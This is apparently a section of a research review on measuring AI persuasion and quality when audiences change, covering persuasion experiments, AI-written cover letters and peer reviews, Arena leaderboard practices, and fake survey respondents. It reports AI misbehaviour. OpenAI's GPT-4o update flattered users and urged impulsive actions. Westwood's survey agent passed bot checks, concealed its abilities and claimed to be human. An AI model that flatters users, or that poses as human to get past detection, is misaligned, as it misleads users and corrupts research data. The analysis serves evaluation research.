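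Broockman and Kalla, in *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, tested the second part of that explanation during the 2020 presidential election. They showed 291 messages to a total of 113,742 people and found that voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about. If the same holds for AI, which persuades largely by supplying many facts, its advantage would shrink as other sources spread those facts. This would be a competition effect, with the competition coming from newspapers and television as well as other chatbots.

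None of these studies follows one technique over the years as more campaigns adopt it. The Ohio result comes closest, but the date, the news and the amount of rival advertising all changed together. Kalla and Broockman note that an additional contact raises turnout less in competitive general elections, though the effect is still positive, which is consistent with crowding but does not prove it.

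Repeating a message for months does not guarantee an effect either. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media advertisements against Donald Trump in five battleground states. The programme had no detectable average effect on whether people voted. The experiment measured only turnout, so it does not show whether the advertisements changed anyone's preference.

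One exception to the pattern of null results comes from Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation, which ran early experiments to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on similar people. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. Kalla and Broockman warn in their longer paper that such results could be flukes, and the results rest partly on comparisons without random assignment. An AI system that talks with millions of people could run such experiments much more cheaply than a canvassing organisation.

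### Hearing both sides

Individual randomisation is the strength of these field experiments, but it also limits what they show. An opposing campaign doesn't know who is in the treatment group, so it can't direct its reply only at those people. The experiments therefore measure what one more contact adds while everything else stays the same, not what would happen if every campaign doubled its efforts at once.

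Framing experiments deal with competition more directly. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises one consideration, such as describing a public rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Kalla and Broockman cite work by James Druckman in which hearing both sides of a debate limited framing effects and often eliminated them. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but small ones where frames competed. The participants mostly read short texts, though, whereas a chatbot can answer the other side's specific points.

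In the trials by Velez, Chen and Hackenburg and their colleagues, each participant dealt with an AI system that argued only one side. Velez's chatbots argued both for and against UBI, but to different people. Researchers who study AI debate, by contrast, set two models against each other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), each debater had three turns to convince a judge. But the judge was another language model, so the experiment can't show how far people's opinions would move.

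A suitable test would randomly assign people to hear an AI system argue for a policy, hear one argue against it, hear both in either order, or hear neither. This would show whether the effect of hearing both equals the sum of the separate effects.

### When a small average effect matters

Velez and colleagues caution that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose a million people vote on a ballot measure, 400,000 of them use the same chatbot, and it moves 1% of those users from one side to the other. Those 4,000 switched votes would change the margin by 8,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. Campaign contact has worked most reliably in ballot measure contests, which have no party labels.

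The one-in-a-hundred figure is very uncertain, since the trial's interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. It also comes from an issue that the researchers chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. But they kept the hidden instruction mild and did not train the models to be more persuasive. A determined company could use a stronger instruction and train its models to persuade, or could steer answers on many issues at once, although outside auditors who regularly put the same questions to the chatbot would then have more chances to catch it.

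Open persuasion could also become routine. One open conversation had about ten times the average effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion, so if one person in ten had such a conversation, the average effect across the whole population would be about the same. Knowing about the attempt may not protect people much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by 9.1 points even when researchers had told them that an AI would try to persuade them. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. A similar warning reduced persuasion by 6.8 points in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The two estimates differ, but the one from *Just the Facts* is too imprecise to rule out a substantial reduction.

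Such conversations are still rare. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The people who bring up politics with a chatbot are also likely to be those who follow politics most closely, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

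## Hiring and peer review: when polished writing stopped signalling quality

Employers and scientific reviewers regularly read texts written to persuade them, and a bad choice wastes their money or time. When language models made fluent writing nearly effortless, employers and reviewers had good reason to change what they rewarded.

### How a letter carries information

In economics, a signal is an action that takes money, time or effort and from which other people can infer something they can't observe directly. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. A signal works only if it is easier or less expensive for people who have the hidden quality than for people who lack it.

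Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants for a programming job are able programmers, and a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $3. An able programmer understands the job description quickly and can write such a letter in $1 worth of time. The other 80 would need $5 worth, so they send a standard letter. An employer who hires someone who sent a tailored letter always gets an able programmer. If a language model writes tailored letters for free, all 100 applicants send one, and an employer who picks among them gets an able programmer one time in five.

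### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the job description.

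Before ChatGPT, the letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, though the average time spent was only a minute and a half. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a letter in one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Letters written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on an AI-written letter tended to have lower scores.

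| Observed on the site | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one extra point | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |
| Added chance of five-star completion per extra point, among hired workers | 1.7 points | 0.0 points |

Each dollar value is the price cut that would have raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a better letter did. The value of a better letter fell by 42% per standard deviation but by 64% per point, because the letters had become more varied, so one standard deviation covered more points. Galdin and Silbert write in their abstract that employers would pay for tailoring before language models "but not after". This overstates the change, since a better letter was still worth about $15.

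Competition also grew, from an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and an application's chance of success fell by 55%. The same letter would therefore have done worse in 2024 both because it faced more rivals and because employers gave it less weight. The dollar values come from comparing applications for the same job, so the increase in rivals is unlikely to explain why those values fell.

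Nobody can observe workers' ability directly, so the site's records do not show whether employers began hiring less able workers. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability with a model fitted only to data from before ChatGPT. They assumed that workers choose their price and effort to maximise their expected gain, and that employers interpret both correctly on average. When they simulated the same market without letters, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers had to rely more on price.

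This simulation is more extreme than what happened, because real letters kept more than half of their value per standard deviation. The share of jobs that led to a hire was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99%. These figures don't rule out a fall in ability, since a less able worker might finish the job but do it worse.

### Letters written without the tool also lost value

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same tool using more than 5 million letters from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job description, and they knew which letters workers had written with the tool. After the launch, tailoring became a much weaker predictor of whether an employer contacted the applicant:

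| Group | Fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks |
|---|---|
| All letters | 52% |
| Letters written with the tool | 70% |
| Letters written without it | 36% |
| Letters read by employers who had hired before | 51% |
| Letters read by employers who had not | 28% |

Workers used the tool for only about 17% of letters, but the reward for tailoring also fell for letters written without it. This is strong evidence of an audience effect, because a worker who still wrote every letter by hand would have gained less from the effort. Some of those other letters may have come from ChatGPT, so 36% is not a clean estimate for human writing. Cui and colleagues also found that the advantage over the least tailored letters shrank at every level of tailoring, so the link did not weaken only because more letters were now highly tailored.

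Employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation on the site when deciding whom to contact. This may explain why Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rates of interviews, hires and completed jobs. But reputation does little to help newcomers, and employers elsewhere may have no such record.

Easy access to AI text doesn't always make human writing less valuable. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued high-quality letters written by people more. The employers on Freelancer.com couldn't see who had used the tool, which may be why they discounted tailored letters more broadly.

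### Complex prose in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in science. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without formal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a detector that compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human and AI writing, and measured complexity with a readability formula based on sentence and word length.

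Among papers from 2023 onwards with no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, whereas among AI-assisted papers, the more complex ones were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, followed the same pattern.

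This reversal doesn't establish that reviewers changed their standards. Both groups of papers came out in the same period, and complex prose still correlated with success in the human-written group. The relationship could reverse among AI-assisted papers even if reviewers had always judged only the results. Careful authors with strong results might write precise, complex papers themselves, while authors with thin results might have a model supply more of the text, making it more complex. The Freelancer.com studies are better evidence that the audience changed because they compare the reward for similar letters before and after AI tools arrived.

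After their first AI-assisted abstract, scientists also posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar authors who showed no sign of using AI, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that AI may not have caused the difference, since an author in a productive period has more chances to be detected using it.

### When a conference accepts a fixed share

Submissions to ICLR rose from 4,955 in 2023 to 19,797 in 2026, according to *Record-Breaking Submissions* by the forum user root. The conference accepted between 30.9% and 31.8% of papers each year from 2023 to 2025. NeurIPS, another leading conference, accepted 24.5% of 21,575 papers in 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) describes this rate as on par with earlier years and the decisions as broadly consistent with earlier standards.

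A stable acceptance rate keeps the standard constant only if the average paper stays equally good. Suppose the quality of 1,000 papers follows a standard normal distribution, and a conference accepts the best 31%. A paper needs a quality of about 0.50 to be accepted. If the conference receives another 1,000 papers whose average quality is one standard deviation lower, and still accepts 31%, the cutoff falls to about 0.06. Extra books can't lower the cutoff for a bestseller list in this way, because the list has a fixed number of places. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) gives some support for assuming that AI-assisted papers are weaker, since it found that they received lower ratings overall.

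### Reviews written by AI

When a reviewer has a language model do the review, the score is no longer a person's response to the paper. Pangram ran its detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. With an average of just under four reviews per paper, about 60% of papers would have received at least one of these if they were spread at random.

AI-written reviews can raise a paper's average score. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 human-written and 9,000 AI-written ICLR reviews of papers about language models. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, and tended to mention different strengths and weaknesses. If one of a paper's four reviewers uses AI and gives a score 0.3 points higher as a result, the paper's average rises by less than 0.1. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found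 that AI-assisted reviews were especially favourable to AI-assisted papers, so the effect may be larger for those papers.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a stricter approach in 2026. It banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them within limits. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected to them, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of the papers' quality.

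ICML also used random assignment to compare the two policies, as ICML's *LLM Policy* explains. But one of its measures can't fairly compare human and AI reviews. ICML asked senior reviewers to rate each review from 0 to 6, and the form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), listed "a review that appears to be fully LLM-generated" as an example of a 0. A useful AI-written review could therefore get the lowest rating simply because a senior reviewer recognised it as AI-written.

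### The same paper a year later

"AI writes a paper that a leading conference would accept" is a reception measure, like "AI writes a bestseller". It may seem a firmer milestone because experts make the decision, but the result can also depend on the conference's rules.

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, began requiring authors to write most of the text themselves. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review for breaking this rule and asked for proof that another 123 had complied. The chairs argued that AI-generated text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, so submitting it leaves reviewers to check it.

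The organisers used Pangram's detector and automatically rejected any paper with at least 90% of its passages flagged as AI-generated. At 50% or more, they rejected a paper if its authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. At 80% or more, they could also reject it because of its authors' other submissions. Two identical papers could therefore get different verdicts. A mostly AI-written paper that reviewers would have judged on its argument in 2025 could be rejected unread in 2026.

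These rejections are weak evidence about whether AI can write a good position paper. Acceptances are also hard to interpret, because the detector misses some AI-written papers. When the organisers tested it on ten papers generated by ChatGPT, three scored below the threshold for automatic rejection.

No study described here gave an old paper to a new group of reviewers, so the size of the audience effect in peer review is unknown. The change in rules alone makes the comparison between years invalid.

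### Did readers simply become more accurate?

An employer who stops paying extra for a cover letter that anyone can generate has corrected a mistake. Similarly, a reviewer who is no longer impressed by elegant sentences may look harder at the results. If so, the reviewer's verdict has become a better measure.

The evidence from Freelancer.com partly supports this view. By 2024, tailored letters no longer predicted five-star work, so employers were right to pay less for them. But ignoring the letters doesn't replace the information they used to provide. In the example with 100 applicants, an employer who ignores them still finds an able programmer only one time in five. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, generative AI also reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School.

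In science, complex AI-assisted papers have a low success rate, possibly because reviewers recognised weak research despite the polished writing. Publication and review scores can't show whether those papers deserved to fail, because both reflect reviewers' own judgments. Researchers would need an independent measure, such as whether other scientists could replicate the results.

Even if reviewers did become more accurate, AI systems would be harder to compare across years, because reviewers in 2026 might reject a fluent paper with little substance that would have passed in 2023. Greater accuracy is also hard to define for novels, because a reader's judgment of a novel can't be checked the way a judgment of code can be checked by running the program.

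## Engagement counts, preference votes and online panels

Employers and reviewers are identifiable people with a reason to judge carefully. Companies that run music services and chatbots collect far more responses but know much less about who or what produced them. Their products can also influence the responses, because a service that learns what users approve of can change its output to get more approval.

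### What engagement counts record

| Count | What it records | How it can rise without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes with the app open | A chatbot takes six messages to give an answer that would fit in one |
| Streams | Plays longer than a minimum, often 30 seconds | A playlist runs on in an empty room |
| Clicks | The decision to open something | A headline promises more than the article delivers |
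| Return visits | Users who come back within a set period | Leaving would mean losing saved files |

The choice of what to count can also reward the wrong behaviour. Arena, the company behind the best-known chatbot leaderboard, also ranks AI agents by signals such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections. Its "steerability" score used to credit an agent for fixing a mistake right after a user pointed it out. Agents that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and an agent that made none earned no credit. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company corrected this in September 2026 by scoring every turn it can judge.

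Users also overlook some failures, such as an agent taking an action that nobody authorised. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's announcements, reports that in November 2026 the company stopped relying on users' complaints to find these failures and had AI judges review whole sessions instead. Most models' measured failure rates rose because the judges caught more and applied revised criteria.

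### Plays without listeners

Music streaming provides a measured example of the counting effect. On Deezer, the monthly share of AI-track streams that were fraudulent peaked at 85% in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*. Across the whole catalogue, the share was about 8%.

The Next Web (2026) describes the usual streaming fraud scheme. Someone generates thousands of songs, uploads them and pays for bots to play them. Streaming services divide a shared pot of royalties according to plays, so the fake plays take money from other artists. AI makes this easier by supplying enough songs to spread the plays thinly. A million plays would look suspicious on one unknown song but might not if spread across 10,000.

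At that rate, AI tracks get about 0.2–0.5% of genuine plays, compared with 1–3% of all the streams Deezer counts. Fake plays of AI tracks would account for between a tenth and a third of all fraud on Deezer. Most fraudulent plays would therefore be of other music, so fraud also inflates play counts for human-made songs.

These estimates use the worst month's rate and rely on Deezer's own classification, which would miss any bot that behaves like a listener. Wendel notes that Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated, which reduces the incentive to cheat but doesn't show how many manipulated streams Deezer misses.

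### How votes become a rating

Arena's leaderboard, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks AI systems by preference votes. It counts only votes cast before the site reveals the systems' names, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. If R is a system's rating, the model gives the probability that A beats B as

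P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. In an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which uses votes released in July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1124 and its smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash is rated 1061. The 63-point gap means Pro should win about 59% of their contests. Conversely, if these were the only two systems and Pro won 59 of 100 votes, the gap would be 400 × log₁₀(59/41), or about 63 points.

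The predictions depend only on the difference between two systems' ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so someone has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average rating to 1,000. An unchanged system would then lose points whenever stronger ones joined.

In November 2026, Arena began anchoring its agent scores to a set of established models to prevent such drops. Anchoring protects a score from changes in the average strength of rival models, but not from changes among the voters. If voters grew tired of the older models' habits, newer models would gain points on an anchored voting scale without having improved.

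The results also depend on the mix of voters. Suppose system A beats system B 70% of the time among people who want detailed answers and 40% of the time among people who want short ones. If 60% of voters want detail, A wins 58% of votes and leads by 56 Elo points. If only 30% do, A wins 49% and trails by 7 Elo points, although neither system has changed.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, one in ten of which it had already been turning into a contest between two systems. The requests in these contests were longer and harder than in the existing ones. Voters also favoured the answer on the left and systems from the same company as the one they had just been using. Arena added terms to its statistical model to cancel both biases, which it could find only because it knew each answer's position and each system's maker.

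### Testing many versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4.

This practice can raise a score through luck alone. Each measured rating is a system's true strength plus random error, and the highest of several ratings probably has a favourable error. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

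Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, about 20 points for each. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the error. With margins of that size, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

The two sides disagree much more about the effect of testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results for its simulation. In one place, testing 10 versions gains about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 gains about 50. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

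A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the gain from luck alone. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions should score about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) above their average. This gain shrinks as new votes come in after release.

The advantage lasts if the versions really differ, because the company has found the one Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit of testing, since it helps companies identify their best model. Singh and colleagues argue that it can produce models suited to the leaderboard instead of better models in general. Arena's description fits better the more closely its voters resemble the people who will use the model.

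The Llama 4 release shows that the two can differ. The version that Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena then added the publicly available version separately and said it would tighten its rules.

Companies can also train their models on the questions voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data helps a model answer this kind of request,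 but not how many human votes the model would win.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies and reports annualised revenue of $100 million.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model that it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows every company to test multiple versions. These rules deal with unequal access and most of the luck. But Arena still gives the results for unreleased versions only to the company that made them. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score. Without those scores, readers can't tell how many versions a company tested to get a high rating.

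### Style and accuracy

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has neater formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The adjusted rating estimates how often a system would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

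Style control adjusts only for the features it measures, so it would not correct for flattery or a confident tone. It can also remove credit for useful formatting, since a list may make instructions easier to follow.

In July 2026, Arena measured accuracy directly by having AI search agents check more than 2 million factual claims from answers on the site. Accuracy and voters' preferences were only weakly correlated, and the scores of most top models fell as Arena gave accuracy more weight. On the main text leaderboard, 87% of claims were true and answers averaged five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim.

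The agents can make mistakes too, but the weak correlation is plausible because people rarely check facts before voting. Arena now offers a ranking that gives accuracy a default weight of 25%, though users have to switch it on.

Arena has also begun replacing some voters with reward models, which are AI systems trained to predict people's preferences from past votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a service launched in July 2026 uses them to rank models. If nobody retrains a reward model, its scores stay based on the same votes, which makes results from different years easier to compare. But those scores could be wrong for a style that the votes didn't include, and they wouldn't change when people grew tired of an old one.

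### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

User approval can mislead a company about its own product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

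Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery. It released the update because of the users' positive response.

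Quick ratings miss consequences that take time to appear. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a business plan with a serious flaw. If ChatGPT praises the plan, the user may give the response a thumbs-up within seconds, and nobody goes back to change the rating if the business fails a year later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that users can prefer a model that its own developer considers worse. The evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish figures for the effect of each change. OpenAI has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when user tests look good.

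### AI agents that answer surveys

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting their own participants, as in the rating studies and persuasion experiments. Many recruit through online panels, which are pools of people paid to take surveys, so they depend on the panel company to supply real people.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to test whether researchers could notice a fake respondent. The agent receives an invented age, education, income and home state, and it keeps its earlier answers in memory. It sends each question to a language model (mainly OpenAI's o4-mini) for a reply, then imitates a person's reading time, mouse movements and typing errors.

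The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It also hid abilities that would have revealed it as an AI. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code, it declined to do them 97.7% of the time. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

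A few such agents could change the result of a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and found that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. A candidate who leads by 20 people, for example, falls behind if 21 fake respondents choose the rival. But the agents would first have to join the panel and be invited to the poll, and Westwood did not test whether they could.

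In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that panel companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track accounts and devices over time, so an agent has to do more than pass one survey. They also object that Westwood groups fully automated respondents with people who get help from a chatbot.

That kind of help is more common. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines this practice and the risk that it makes answers more alike. A researcher studying how people describe their own views would then partly be studying a chatbot's wording. Such answers don't show that people's own vocabulary or tastes have moved towards AI, because a respondent can paste in a sentence without adopting its style.

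### How many respondents are AI

A 2026 study funded by Prolific looked for fully automated respondents on 13 survey platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the platforms. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from the thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. The researchers concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. The same pattern would appear if the tool caught crude bots but missed sophisticated agents. In a trial, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but the AI surveys came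 from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own.

Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detector. Rothschild and colleagues (one works for Prolific and another used to advise it) complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. Outsiders therefore can't test Westwood's agent against Prolific's detector, which would be the most useful experiment.

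Dishonest people may still be a larger problem than AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English and took surveys for money.

### What fake respondents do to an experiment

If a share p of an experiment's participants are AI agents, the measured effect is

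(1 − p) × effect on people + p × effect on agents

Agents can still respond to the treatment when random assignment spreads them evenly between the groups. Westwood's agent could usually work out a study's purpose, and did so in at least 85% of trials of a well-known experiment on support for military strikes. An agent would exaggerate the effect if it then gave the answers the researcher seemed to want, and would dilute it if it ignored the treatment.

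Suppose a persuasive message moves people by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Agents that guess the purpose move by 20 points, and those that ignore the message don't move at all. The two rates below are close to those that Prolific's tool found:

| Share of agents | Measured effect if agents guess the purpose | Measured effect if agents ignore the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 points | 5.0 points |
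| 16% | 7.4 points | 4.2 points |

At a 1% share, agents hardly affect an average, although they could still decide a close poll. At 16%, they could make an unchanged message look almost 50% more persuasive. If the share rose from 1% to 16% between two rounds of a study, researchers might conclude that the public had become easier or harder to persuade, even though people's responses had stayed the same.

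Persuasion experiments face an additional risk, because an AI participant would turn the conversation into one AI system trying to persuade another. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded participants who failed an attention check, but Westwood's agent almost always passes such checks. The Hackenburg results don't depend on that check alone. The AI persuaders also did much better than the human ones, and AI participants could have created that gap only by responding differently to the two.

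How a survey recruits people can reduce the risk. According to Westwood, panels that anyone can join are the most exposed, and surveys that contact people through randomly chosen addresses or phone numbers are probably immune. But if the survey is online, someone who was properly invited could still have an AI agent complete it.

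## How to test persuasion and social skill when the audience is changing

Researchers who want to track whether AI systems are becoming better persuaders need to hold the audience fixed, so that any change in the score comes from the systems. If they want to estimate how much influence a system could have now, they need to test it on today's audience and have participants encounter it about as often as people do in ordinary life.

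A single score can't measure both AI progress and a model's current effect on the public. Suppose a model moved public opinion by 10 points in 2024. Its replacement would have moved that same public by 14, but people have since become warier, and in 2026 it moves them by only 8. The rise from 10 to 14 is the one to record as AI progress. An estimate of the new model's effect on next month's election should start from 8 and be reduced to allow for voters who never talk with the model.

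### An anchor message in two different years

Nobody can recruit the public of 2024 in 2026, so researchers can only approximate a fixed audience. The simplest way is to repeat an anchor item in each round of testing. These are invented results for an anchor message and the newest model in each year:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor message | 6 points | 4 points |
| Newest model | 10 points | 9 points |
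| Model's lead over the anchor | 4 points | 5 points |
| Model's score divided by the anchor's | 1.67 | 2.25 |

Although the raw score fell from 10 to 9, the newer model did better relative to the anchor. The anchor's text is the same in both years, so apart from sampling error, its drop from 6 to 4 comes from a change in the people or in what was happening around them.

How much better the newer model is depends on how the audience changed. Comparing the leads assumes that every message lost the same number of points, in this case 2, so the newer model's 9 would have been 11 with year one's audience. Comparing the ratios assumes that every message lost the same proportion of its effect. The anchor kept two thirds of its effect, so the newer model's 9 would have been 13.5. In terms of measurement invariance, the first assumption corresponds to a change in the intercept τ and the second to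 a change in the loading λ.

A second, stronger anchor can help decide between the two assumptions. If it scored 9 in year one, it should score 7 in year two under the first and 6 under the second.

Both calculations go wrong if people have learned to resist AI style in particular. For example, an older chatbot may have written the anchor in a style that readers now recognise and discount, while the newer model writes differently and people are otherwise as open to persuasion as before. The newer model would then also have scored 9 in year one, one point below its predecessor, even though its lead and ratio both rose.

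If a person wrote the anchor, the error is reversed, and the calculations underestimate the newer model. Suppose every message lost 2 points, and resistance to AI style lowered the newer model's score by another 3. The newer model would have scored 14 in year one, more than either calculation gives.

| How the audience changed | Newer model's score with year one's audience | Change from the older model's 10 |
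|---|---|---|
| Every message lost 2 points | 11 | +1 |
| Every message lost a third of its effect | 13.5 | +3.5 |
| Only the anchor's old AI style lost its effect | 9 | −1 |
| Every message lost 2 points, and AI style lost 3 more | 14 | +4 |

Comparing responses to an anchor by a person and one by an older AI system would show whether people had become more resistant to AI style, but not how much of that resistance applies to a newer system with a different style. For written messages, researchers could have people rewrite the newer system's arguments in their own words and test both versions.

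Sampling error is a more ordinary problem. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over laypeople had a margin of error of 1.5 points. If the leads in both years of the example had that margin, the rise from 4 to 5 points would have a margin of about 2.1 points and could easily be due to chance. Cutting the 2.1-point margin to 1 point would take about 4.5 times as many conversations.

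### Choosing an anchor

Google DeepMind's manipulation tests include something close to an anchor. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read six flip cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side and, for half of this group, to use manipulative tactics.

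Because the text on the cards is fixed, researchers could show the same cards to a new audience each year. But the cards' persuasiveness varied by subject and was highest for supplements, where the AI had the least advantage over them. In that study, people who talked with the model that was not told to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards.

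Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the presentation may explain part of this. The supplement cards appeared as reviews from focus groups, the investment cards as analysts' views, and the policy cards as summaries of search results. The effect of such presentation can also change over time. Readers used to AI summaries at the top of a search page may now assume that a machine wrote the policy cards.

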